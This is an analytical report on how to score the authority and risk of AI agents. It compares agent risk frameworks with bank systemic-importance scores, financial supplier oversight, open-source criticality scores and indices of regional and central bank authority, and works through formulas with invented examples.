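The questionnaire includes a question, in a separate checklist, about whether an agent processes financial transactions. The answer affects which controls the framework recommends but not the tier, and no question covers the amount.

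### Degree of Autonomy: how closely should a bank test an agent?

A numerical score can leave more room for growth. *Recursive Governance* offers one for banks, which already keep inventories of the statistical models they use for lending and trading and test the important ones more strictly. Its Degree of Autonomy score is meant to extend this practice to AI agents. Despite the name, autonomy is only one of three inputs:

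- **Impact (I)** is the worst financial or operational harm from a wrong or manipulated output, from 1 to 10. An agent whose advice a person uses for consequential decisions gets 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10.
- **Autonomy (A)** runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At 4, the agent refers exceptions to a person and handles routine work alone.
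- **Tool complexity (T)** is a weighted count of the agent's registered tools. A tool that reads internal data counts 0.5, and one that reads an outside source counts 1. A tool that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes counts 5. The total cannot exceed 20.

The formula is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, the riskiest tier, which reverses the order used in TrustX. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and agents with lower scores are in Tier 3. Before deployment, a Tier 1 agent must pass tests against malicious prompts and supply at least 500 samples of its stated reasoning, while a Tier 3 agent needs only checks on its outputs.

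For the refund agent, an impact of 6 and autonomy of 4 seem reasonable. It has two tools for irreversible actions (refunds and messages) and one that reads orders, so T is 10.5. The score is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 18.6, which is in Tier 2. If a person had to approve every refund, autonomy would fall to 1 and the score to 7.8. If the limit instead rose to $20,000 and the assessor raised impact to 9, the score would be 25.8.

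Unlike the TrustX tier, this score can reflect both changes. But the formula has no entry for a spending limit or an account balance, so the larger limit affects the score only through an assessor's judgement of impact. One assessor might raise impact to 9 and another might leave it at 6. The formula accounts for reversibility more directly, by counting a tool for irreversible changes twice as much as one for reversible changes.

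Multiplying impact by autonomy makes potential harm count more when nobody reviews the agent's actions. One extra point of impact adds 2.4 to the score at autonomy 4 but only 0.6 at autonomy 1. The direction seems right, but both inputs, like the AIVSS ratings, only rank levels from low to high.

#### Why the score caps tools

Without the cap, a long list of harmless tools could outweigh everything else. *Recursive Governance* illustrates this with an agent that indexes a company's logs and documents. The agent has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. A simple sum of I × A and the tool weights would give 2 + 30 = 32. That would rank it eighth among the paper's 17 invented agents, above agents that value collateral and raise alerts when a trading limit is breached. With the cap and the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, it scores 9.2, ranks eleventh and falls into Tier 3.

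Contrary to the paper's summary, adding tools can be enough to move an agent to a higher tier, even with the cap. The cap limits tools to 8 points, so they can't supply all of the 15.2 points needed for Tier 2. But an agent with impact 5 and autonomy 3 has 9.0 points before counting tools. If its owner adds 40 read-only tools, its score rises to 17.0 and it moves from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

A cap on the total also hides dangerous tools. Four tools that send wire transfers reach the cap of 20, so the next forty add nothing. Those four also get the same score as 40 tools that look up internal data. A separate cap for read-only tools would have kept them from inflating the score without also capping wire-transfer tools.

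#### What the simulation tested

A simulation uses the same 17 agents, whose scores range from 35.2 for one that runs trades to 1.6 for one that feeds a status dashboard. Fifteen links show which agents use the output of others. The simulation forced the trading agent to fail its test and then blocked every agent that depended on it, directly or indirectly. This stopped six agents and left the other ten running.

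The paper had already proved that this result follows from the blocking rule, so the simulation mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly. The rule blocks an agent if something upstream has failed, and it doesn't use the agent's Degree of Autonomy score.

The software calculates a second score for reviewers, which adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. This raised the score of an agent that formats reports from 4.8 to 29.8. The score rose because the agent relied on faulty data, which made it less trustworthy, not because it had gained any permissions.

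A second part of the simulation tested an alarm for changes in the agents' reasoning. The researchers used artificial data to represent the reasoning and altered the data for the seven failed or blocked agents. The alarm flagged those seven and none of the other ten. This is mildly encouraging for the alarm, but it is no evidence that agents with higher scores do more harm, because the simulated agents took no actions.

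### AURA: should this action go ahead?

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores individual actions. A company can use the framework to review an agent before deployment, or the agent can use it while running to decide whether an action needs a safeguard or a person's attention.

Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for every combination of a dimension, such as privacy, and a context, meaning a situation in which the action might happen. A language model proposes the scores, and people can correct them. AURA then calculates a weighted sum called gamma:

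γ = Σ (dimension weight × Σ (context weight × score))

The inner sum is a weighted average of one dimension's scores across contexts, because the context weights for each dimension add up to 1. The outer sum multiplies each dimension's average by its importance weight and adds the results. Dividing by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

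Take a $200 refund, and suppose that 80% of the context weight goes to ordinary customers and 20% to accounts with signs of fraud. The scores and weights are invented:

| Dimension | Weight | Ordinary customer | Suspicious account | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Fairness | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Gamma is (2 × 0.34) + 0.10 + 0.30 = 1.08. The weights add up to 4, so the normalised score is 27. Under Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample thresholds, actions below 30 go ahead automatically, so the refund would go ahead. Actions from 30 to 60 get some safeguard, and those above 60 go to a person.

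If the company cared more about money and gave financial loss a weight of 6, the same refund by the same agent would score 30.5 and need a safeguard.

The low average also hides the 0.9 for suspicious accounts. Satta Chiris and Mishra add a second number, the variance, to show whether risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. They convert it to a concentration score from 0 to 100, which is about 44 for this refund. They recommend reviewing the outliers when an action has a low average and a high variance. AURA keeps some of the information lost in averaging, but operators only see it if they look at both numbers.

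What AURA covers depends heavily on the chosen dimensions. Satta Chiris and Mishra derive a core set of universal dimensions from 11 existing governance frameworks, where the most common themes are accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and human oversight. They suggest giving these dimensions 50% of the weight, dimensions specific to the field 40%, and dimensions specific to the action 10%. If one company added reversibility or spending as a dimension and another didn't, their scores would measure different things.

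Scoring one action at a time also doesn't account for how many actions an agent takes. If each refund scores 27, 500 refunds in a day could all go ahead. AURA stores past assessments and can reuse them for similar actions. This saves computing time, but the 500th refund would probably get less scrutiny than the first.

### Which ingredients the scores cover

The refund agent has a flaw rated High, is in TrustX's top tier and the middle tier of the Degree of Autonomy score, and takes actions that AURA rates Low. These results are consistent because the instruments score different things: a flaw, a deployment's worst feature, an agent's overall potential for harm and a single payment. Converting them to a common scale and averaging them would therefore make no sense.

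The table compares what they record about authority.

| Instrument | Breadth of access | Reversibility | Controllable resources | Unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS v0.8 | Yes, through tools, identity and effects on other systems | No | No | Whether a person approves |
| TrustX ARC | Yes, through system reach and action authority | Yes, in three steps | No amounts | Degree of oversight |
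| Degree of Autonomy | Yes, as a capped count of tools | Yes, through tool weights | Only within the judgement of impact | Degree of oversight |
| AURA | Only if someone adds it | Only if someone adds it | Only if someone adds it | Partly, through human oversight |

None of these instruments has an input for the rate of unsupervised action, and neither do the autonomy levels. They also have no separate input for money, unless an AURA user adds one. They focus most on access, probably because most of them came from security and compliance work, where people already keep lists of systems and permissions.

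The published support for these scores includes no comparison with observed harm. OWASP's examples are scenarios that its own team rated, and it describes its value of 0.67 for strong defences as provisional until companies report how well their defences work. Liu and colleagues' scores describe typical agents, not ones they assessed, and the 17 agents in *Recursive Governance* are invented. Satta Chiris and Mishra present their cut-offs at 30 and 60 only as a sample.

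A fair test of whether a score predicts losses would have to compare agents under similar controls, or use scores that nobody had acted on. If a company just rated its agents and checked a year later whether the higher-rated ones had caused larger losses, the results would be hard to interpret. Agents with high scores get stricter controls, so they might cause fewer losses because the score was right.

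Even a good comparison of scores with harm would not fully test a measure of authority. A well-run payments agent could move millions of dollars for years without a loss, so a low score would match its record but understate its authority. A more informative test would give testers control of each agent in a copy of the company's systems and measure how much they could change. If testers could move more money or delete more records with the higher-scoring agents, the score would be measuring something close to authority.

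## How are critical dependencies and public authority scored?

Regulators score banks, technology suppliers and software packages by how much depends on them. Political scientists score how much authority governments have given to regions and central banks. None of these measures covers AI agents, but several have been used long enough to show their weaknesses, including how people respond when a score costs them money.

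### Banks as shares of a world total

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses first). The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, scores these banks every year. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up, publishes the resulting list of "global systemically important banks", or G-SIBs.

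The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021) scores a bank by how much damage its failure would do, regardless of how likely it is to fail, so a bank doesn't get a lower score for being well run. This makes the score closer to a measure of authority than the risk scores for AI agents, which fall when a company improves its defences.

Five categories each make up 20% of the score:

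- **Size** is the bank's total exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised to lend.
- **Cross-jurisdictional activity** covers what it is owed and owes abroad.
- **Interconnectedness** covers what it is owed by and owes to other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability** covers services that customers might struggle to get elsewhere: custody (holding securities for clients), payments, underwriting new shares and bonds, and trading.
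- **Complexity** covers privately negotiated derivatives, "Level 3" assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 1% of the total therefore gets 100 points for that indicator. Indicators count equally within a category, except that custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting or trading volume. The final score is the average of the five category scores.

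The totals and thresholds are on a web page, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Total exposures were €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, so a bank with €1,123 billion would get 100 points for size. Here is an invented bank of that size that specialises in custody:

| Category | The bank's share of each total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.0% of exposures | 100 |
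| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 1.2% of claims, 1.8% of liabilities | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | 1.0% of assets, 2.0% of liabilities, 0.6% of securities | 120 |
| Substitutability | 18% of custody, 6% of payments, 0.6% of underwriting, 0.6% of trading | 820, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 0.9% of derivatives, 0.3% of Level 3 assets, 0.6% of securities for trading or sale | 60 |

The average is (100 + 150 + 120 + 500 + 60) / 5 = 186. Without the cap on substitutability, it would be 250.

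The Committee introduced the cap because it found in 2013 that this category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. The January 2021 edition of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* included a plan to look for a replacement for the cap, but the November 2021 edition keeps the cap and no longer includes that plan. The cap has the same drawback as the top tier in TrustX, which is that further increases don't raise the score. If the custody bank's share of world custody rose from 18% to 30%, its score would still be 186.

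Each bank's score puts it in a "bucket" that determines how much extra capital it must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk). The counts below come from Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest list.

| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
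| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

If the custody bank had €300 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €3 billion of extra capital with the cap and €4.5 billion without it. Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty to discourage banks from growing further.

Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). In the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the complexity category contributed most to changes in scores, and Portfolio reports the same for 2026. Because the Committee publishes the indicators as well as the scores, an outsider can check why a bank moved. An authority index would also need to publish its indicators,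 since a rise in a score could come from larger budgets, wider permissions or fewer approvals.

Supervisors can override the formula, but only in exceptional cases. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it. The opposite applies to foreign supervisors. An international index of AI authority could use a similar rule, because governments may be tempted to be lenient with their own AI companies.

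### Growth that a share leaves out

A share measures a bank against other banks. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, total exposures in the sample rose by 14%. A bank that also grew by 14% would have had the same size score at both dates.

A bank's score can also rise when the bank hasn't changed. The sample's derivatives had a total face value of €637,191 billion at the end of 2014 and €502,645 billion three years later. A bank that held €20,000 billion throughout would have gone from 314 to 398 points on the derivatives indicator because other banks had cut back.

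Likewise, if every AI agent's spending limit doubled, each agent's share of the total would not change. Shares are useful for identifying who holds the most authority, but an index that tracks growth also needs the total. The Basel Committee publishes its totals back to 2013, so readers can calculate both shares and growth.

American regulators also use a second method, which multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed coefficients, so a bank's score rises when it grows, even if every other bank grows equally fast. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed new coefficients with annual adjustments for inflation and real economic growth. For AI, adjusting for inflation makes sense because a $200 refund limit is worth less each year. Adjusting for economic growth would make the index measure whether AI's authority is growing faster than the economy, which may be the more interesting question.

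### Shrinking for the new year

Supervisors calculate most of the indicators from a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank just above a threshold can therefore lower its capital requirement by shrinking briefly around that date, which regulators call "window dressing".

Suppose a bank scores 232, three points too high for the lowest bucket. UK Finance (2024), a trade body for banks, lists how much each indicator must change to move the overall score by one point. For derivatives, the figure was €916 billion of face value, based on 2022 totals. The bank would have to cut about €2,750 billion, or 9% if it held €30,000 billion. This is less drastic than it sounds, because face value is far larger than the money at risk and banks can cancel contracts that offset each other. If the bank had €300 billion of risk-weighted assets, the cut would reduce the capital it needs by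 €1.5 billion. The same cut would not reduce the capital needed by a bank scoring 280, because that bank would stay in the same bucket.

Researchers used this difference to test whether the score causes window dressing. *The G-SIB framework incentivises window-dressing behaviour*, a Basel Committee working paper, used banks' distance from a threshold to compare those with stronger and weaker incentives. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* describes the data, which are quarterly figures from 2010 to 2022 for 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks held 97% of the face value of the world's privately negotiated derivatives. The data begin before the capital requirements took effect in 2016, so the researchers could also compare behaviour before and after. The researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee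 prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

UK Finance, a banking trade group, argued that clients do less business in December and that EU rules require banks to cancel offsetting contracts regularly. These are real reasons for a year-end dip, but they should affect banks near and far from a threshold about equally, so they don't easily explain a difference between the two groups. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest American banks, pointed out that the study found window dressing in only one of 13 indicators and in three of the six years from 2016 to 2021. UK Finance added that the two activities the study examined, derivatives and repos (short-term loans against securities), make up less than 10% of the score.

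These objections limit how far window dressing can distort a score, but a bank near a threshold only needs to move its score by a few points. UK Finance argued that banks couldn't realistically manipulate their scores, but it chose an example that favoured its argument. It cited total exposures, where moving the score by one point takes a change of €51 billion. For securities held for trading or sale, the figure in its own table is €5 billion.

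In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) consulted on replacing year-end values with averages over the year, and favoured daily averages. UK Finance called these unfeasible because banks calculate most of the indicators from quarterly accounts. It proposed averaging the four quarter-end values, which would make window dressing more expensive but give banks four known dates to prepare for. By that November, the Committee had discussed the comments and planned further work in 2025, according to a reprint of its news in The Global Treasurer, *Basel III Needs To Be Implemented ‘As Soon As Possible’* (2024). It doesn't seem to have adopted averaging since. The next edition of its standard, *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), takes effect in January 2027 and lists only technical amendments as new.

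Window dressing would be much easier with AI agents, because a company that had to report its agents' permissions on 31 December could remove them that morning and restore them the next day with almost no effort. It would be better to report the average and highest levels of permissions over the year, both calculated from a log of every change.

### Technology suppliers that many firms share

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical enough for direct oversight.

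As Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains, the decision rests on four criteria. In summary, they are:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given how many firms it serves and how large they are
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how much they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier

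A 2024 European Commission regulation adds thresholds for an initial screening of suppliers. One is that a supplier's customers make up 10% of the firms in a category, such as insurers, and another is that they hold 10% of that category's total assets. Further tests cover whether the customers include systemically important institutions and how many customers would find it hard to switch suppliers.

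A supplier's share of firms can differ greatly from its share of those firms' assets. Suppose one supplier runs claims software for 30 of a country's 200 insurers (15%), but they are small and hold only 3% of all insurers' assets. Another supplier serves four insurers (2%) that hold 25% of the assets. A failure at the second supplier could affect far more people.

The EU's three financial supervisors apply judgement after they have the numbers. They collected the registers and then assessed suppliers in detail, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The Spanish market regulator CNMV (2025) adds that national authorities took part in this assessment. In November 2025, the supervisors named 19 critical suppliers. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical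 ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The list still had 19 names in September 2026, when ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026) reported on one of them, Deutsche Telekom.

DORA's most useful feature for an AI index is that its data come from customers. A bank knows which of its functions depend on a supplier, while the supplier may know only how much computing time the bank buys. Similarly, an insurer knows whether its AI agent settles claims or summarises the news, but the company that built the model might not. The registers can also reveal shared dependencies. If 30 insurers bought claims agents from six vendors that all used the same model, a list of vendors would make the market look more diverse than it is.

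Britain has a similar scheme with nine designated firms, including five the government added in November 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, not the whole company. That seems right for AI too, because one company may supply both a harmless writing assistant and an agent that moves money.

### Software packages and easy data

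Open-source software has no supervisors who can demand registers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, instead calculates a criticality score from public data, to help people decide which packages most need their attention. Its formula, by the programmer Rob Pike, appears in the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*:

C = (1 / Σα) × Σ [α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))]

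S is the value of a signal, such as the project's age. α is the signal's weight, and T is the threshold at which the signal reaches its maximum score. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Logarithms reduce the influence of very large numbers. The default settings in the Securing Critical Projects WG's *Criticality Score* include a signal for how many other projects use a package, which has a weight of 2 and a threshold of 500,000. The fraction for that signal goes:

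| Value of the signal | Fraction of full marks |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 |
| 50,000 | 0.82 |
| 500,000 | 1 |
| 5,000,000 | 1 |

Below the threshold, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Age has a weight of 1 and a threshold of 120 months, so a five-year-old project gets 0.86. If these were the only two signals, a five-year-old project with a value of 5,000 on the other signal would score (0.86 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 = 0.72.

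The same method would suit spending limits, which range from cents to millions of dollars. With a threshold of $1 million, the refund agent's $200 limit would score 0.38, and a $20,000 limit would score 0.72. Both limits would put the agent in the same TrustX tier. The drawback is that raising the limit from $20,000 to $1 million would add only 0.28, although it would put far more money at risk.

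OpenSSF's choice of signals is more debatable than its formula. It originally measured how much other projects use a piece of software by counting mentions of it in other developers' notes about their code changes, which is only a rough guide to how many programs would break if it failed. Other signals count contributors, code changes and comments. *The mismeasure of open source* (2026) argues that nearly every such score relies on the same dozen or so signals because anyone can collect them in an afternoon.

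The essay's main example is xz-utils, a small compression tool included in many Linux systems. In 2024, a developer discovered that someone had hidden a back door in it. A 2015 census of open-source projects had given the tool 6 points out of 13, which put it in row 254. A quiet project with one tired maintainer produces few public signs of activity, even if many computers depend on it. The essay still gives the census some credit, and no formula could have predicted the attack. But an AI index that counted tools or downloads because those figures are public could easily underrate important systems in the same way.

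### How concentrated is the authority?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual measure of market concentration. Competition authorities calculate it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The HHI is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

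The HHI for AI agents depends heavily on whether one counts products or the models they run on. Thirty agent products with equal shares would have an HHI of 333. If ten of them ran on each of three models, the HHI for models would be 3,333. Most products in the AI Agent Index do rely on three families of models, though not in equal shares.

Like the Basel shares, the HHI would not change if every agent gained ten times as much authority. Calculating it also requires a quantity to take shares of. Shares of revenue or users are available for some products, but a company with many users may hold little authority over their affairs.

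### Who could take over?

Substitutability is how easily another provider, or people, could take over a function. Basel and DORA both include it, but none of the four ingredients of authority covers it.

Suppose two hospitals use the same agent to schedule operations, with the same permissions, budget and approval rules. The first still has four schedulers, who do the scheduling by hand one day a month. The second dismissed its schedulers two years ago and no longer has a written procedure. Measured by the four ingredients, both agents have the same authority. But if the agent starts making bad decisions, the first hospital can switch it off that afternoon. The second can formally withdraw the agent's authority at any time, but might have to cancel operations to do so, which could cause weeks of disruption.

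Reversibility doesn't measure dependence. A hospital may be able to undo every change an agent makes to its schedule within a minute and still be unable to make tomorrow's schedule without the agent.

Basel measures substitutability through market shares, on the theory that customers of a dominant bank would struggle to replace it. Market share is a rough proxy, because a supplier with 60% of a market can be easy to replace if its rivals use the same file formats, and one with 5% can be irreplaceable to its customers. DORA's question about how hard it would be to switch is better, but customers may not know the answer until they try. The best evidence would come from turning the agent off for a day and recording how much of the work gets done.

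Reporting substitutability next to authority seems better than adding it as a fifth component, because a function can be critical without involving much authority. A hospital may be unable to manage without an agent that only translates patients' letters, even though the agent can't spend money or cancel an operation. A combined score could rank this agent alongside one that can do both.

### The authority of regions

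The Regional Authority Index is the closest existing measure of authority in the ordinary sense. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks developed it with colleagues to compare the formal authority of regional governments across countries and over time. They divide this authority into two parts.

*Self-rule* is a region's authority over the people who live there. It has five dimensions:

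- institutional depth: how far the regional government is more than a branch of the central one (0–3)
- policy scope: the range of policies it controls (0–4)
- fiscal autonomy: its power to set taxes (0–4)
- borrowing autonomy: its freedom to borrow (0–3)
- representation: whether it has its own assembly and executive (0–4)

*Shared rule* is a region's influence over the whole country. It covers national law-making, executive control, fiscal control and borrowing control (0–2 each), and constitutional reform (0–4). For example, German state governments vote on national laws in the Bundesrat, the upper chamber.

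A region's score is the sum of all ten, so the maximum is 30, with 18 for self-rule and 12 for shared rule.

The borrowing scale could almost apply to an AI agent's spending. A region gets 0 if it can't borrow, 1 if it needs the central government's prior approval, 2 if it can borrow within limits without prior approval, and 3 if the central government imposes no limits. The payments agent from the first section would get 1 and the refund agent 2. Like the scales for AI agents, this one leaves out the amounts, so a region that may borrow up to €1 million gets the same score as one that may borrow up to €1 billion.

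Scores for AI agents mostly miss shared rule, which is power over the decisions of other people and agents. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sends no messages and spends no money, so a measure of what it does directly would give it almost no authority. Yet it can veto the coding agent's actions. An agent that drafts a company's spending rules also has influence well beyond its own permissions. An index could have a separate entry for these powers.

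#### From regions to a country

The researchers calculate a country's score by averaging the regional scores at each level of government, weighted by population, and then adding the averages together. Suppose a country has two provinces, one with 60% of the people and a score of 10, and the other with 40% and a score of 20. The provincial average is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 20) = 14. If there are also districts throughout the country that score 5, the country's score is 19.

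Weighting by population measures how much regional authority the average person lives under, but it gives small, powerful regions almost no effect on the national score. Åland, a group of islands with extensive self-government, has about half a percent of Finland's population, so a score of 20 there would add only about 0.1 to the national figure. Similarly, if an AI index weighted agents by their number of users, an agent that runs a power station for one company would count for almost nothing next to millions of shopping assistants.

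Adding the scores for each level of government can count shared authority more than once. A province and a district may both have a say over the same school, much as ten agents may share one bank account. Hooghe and Marks's score measures how much authority each level has, so the sum does not measure how much power has been taken from the central government.

The researchers publish country profiles that explain the scores, so other specialists can challenge individual ones. Similar explanations would help an AI index, since raters disagreed a lot about agents' actions when Cihon and colleagues scored code.

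### Independence on paper

Hooghe and Marks measure formal authority, which laws and constitutions set out. Measures of central bank independence show how far formal authority can differ from authority in practice.

In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index based on central bank laws in 72 countries. They scored 16 legal features from 0 to 1 and divided them into four groups. Rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal had a weight of 20%, the bank's role in making policy 15%, its objectives 15%, and limits on lending to the government 50%. A bank whose law protects the governor, makes stable prices the main goal and forbids loans to the government would score close to 1.

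The researchers also measured how often central bank governors left office, as a sign of how independent the banks were in practice. If governors change more often than governments do, the government is probably replacing those it dislikes. Argentina averaged almost one governor a year between 1950 and 1989, whatever the law said about their terms. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where governor turnover predicted inflation better.

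Turkey is a more recent example. Since 2001, its law has let the central bank choose how to use policy instruments such as interest rates. Between July 2019 and February 2024, five governors left office, and the president dismissed at least three of them. An index that covered only the bank's power over its instruments would have missed these departures.

Turnover is also an imperfect measure, because a central bank governor who always does what the government wants may keep the job for twenty years. A fall in interventions in Claude Code is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean that users are giving it more authority or only that it does what they want.

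An AI agent can have more or less authority in practice than the rules suggest. It gains authority when people approve its actions without reading them. But a company may also allow an agent to issue refunds alone, while staff check each one because they don't trust it. Because Cukierman and colleagues reported the legal index and the turnover rate separately instead of averaging them, they could see that the two measures predicted inflation in different places.

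### Where the comparison fails

Banks must produce audited accounts, and supervisors spend June to August each year checking the data for the G-SIB score. The Basel Committee (2025) then publishes individual banks' indicators alongside the totals. No law requires most companies to keep comparable records of what their AI agents can do, and many don't log what their agents did. Published thresholds would be of little use without data that an outsider could check.

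The G-SIB score also benefits from a common unit, since one can add up banks' exposures in euros and calculate each bank's share. Permission to delete a database has no such unit, and nobody can calculate an agent's share of the world's irreversible actions without deciding whether an email and a bank transfer count the same. Shares would work for agents' budgets, and perhaps for counts of unsupervised actions of one type, such as payments.

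Even then, somebody would have to know the total. Large banks are few and supervisors know all of them, and the number of regions in a country rarely changes. But a developer can start a thousand agents in a minute, and most leave no public trace. The total, and every share calculated from it, would therefore have to be an estimate.

The unit of measurement is also clearer for banks. Basel scores a whole banking group, including its subsidiaries, so a bank can't lower its score by splitting one subsidiary into two. If an AI index scored agents one at a time, a company could lower its scores by dividing one powerful agent into five modest ones with the same combined permissions. Scoring everything one organisation controls would prevent this, but it would combine very different agents into one score.

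Researchers who score regions and central banks have to interpret laws, but the laws are public. An AI agent's permissions are usually in a company's private settings, and they can change without anyone outside the company noticing.

Finally, banks and laws change slowly enough for annual measurement. BNP Paribas, for example, has until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement from the 2026 list. But the refund agent's owner can raise the agent's limit from $200 to $20,000 in a few seconds and lower it again the same day, so an annual survey could miss the period when the agent had the most authority.

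## How should the four ingredients be combined?

None of the three invented agents from the first section is highest on all four ingredients of authority, so their ranking depends on the formula. Suppose a rater scores each of them from 0 to 1, where a high score for irreversibility means that mistakes are hard to undo:

| | Breadth | Irreversibility | Resources | Unsupervised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
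| Coding agent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Refund agent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Payments agent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

These scores are one rater's judgment. The rater gave the refund agent only 0.4 for irreversibility because the retailer can often recover a mistaken refund through the customer's next order, while a large transfer to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover.

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root. For the coding agent, the arithmetic mean is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.425, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is about 0.27. A third option is to keep only the highest score.

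| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.425 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Refund agent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Payments agent | 0.50 | 0 | 0.9 |

The two means rank the agents in opposite orders, even though the underlying scores are the same. The payments agent is first under one and last under the other.

The reason is compensability, the degree to which a high score on one ingredient can make up for a low score on another. Under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on one ingredient offsets a loss of 0.1 on any other, so the payments agent's two scores of 0.9 make up for its zero. Under the geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, but no score can offset a zero.

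The choice of mean also affects how much a given increase raises the index. Raising the coding agent's resources score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase its arithmetic mean by 0.025, and so would raising its unsupervised rate from 0.9 to 1. The geometric mean would rise from 0.27 to 0.32 in the first case but only to 0.28 in the second.

Taking the maximum discards three of the four scores. Like the tiers in TrustX ARC, it flags any agent with one extreme feature, but it gives the coding agent and the payments agent the same score even though they have almost nothing in common.

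Another option is to compare the agents in pairs instead of adding or multiplying their scores. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes methods that record only which of two items is higher on each indicator. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so an extreme score can't make up for several low ones. The three agents here tie under this method, because each beats each of the others on two ingredients and loses on the other two.

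### Should a zero count as zero?

Multiplying the ingredients makes sense if authority requires all of them, because a zero on any one makes the total zero. An agent that prepares payments but can't send them without approval only advises, however much money is in the account. Someone who wants to know which agents could send money without approval would want this one to score zero.

But this argument applies much better to unsupervised action than to the other ingredients. An agent without a budget gets zero for resources, yet it might be able to delete a hospital's records. An agent whose every action is reversible could still take a shop offline for an hour. A formula could therefore average the other three ingredients and multiply the result by the unsupervised rate. That gives 0.24 for the coding agent, 0.16 for the refund agent and 0 for the payments agent, which is yet another ranking.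 The coding agent comes first even though it has a full backup, so this formula isn't an obvious improvement.

The main objection to multiplication is that an agent can score zero overall because a person approves its actions, even when that approval is only a formality. In the first section, an approver had ten minutes to clear 400 payments, or 1.5 seconds for each. If the rater learned this and raised the payments agent's unsupervised score from 0 to 0.2, the agent's geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.42 and it would rank first.

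Raising the unsupervised score from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.20 to the payments agent's geometric mean but only 0.0025 to its arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive near zero, where the data on supervision are least reliable. Some index builders avoid zeros by setting a minimum score, but the choice of minimum can change the ranking. With a minimum of 0.01, the payments agent would score 0.20 and rank below the coding agent, but with a minimum of 0.05 it would score 0.30 and rank above.

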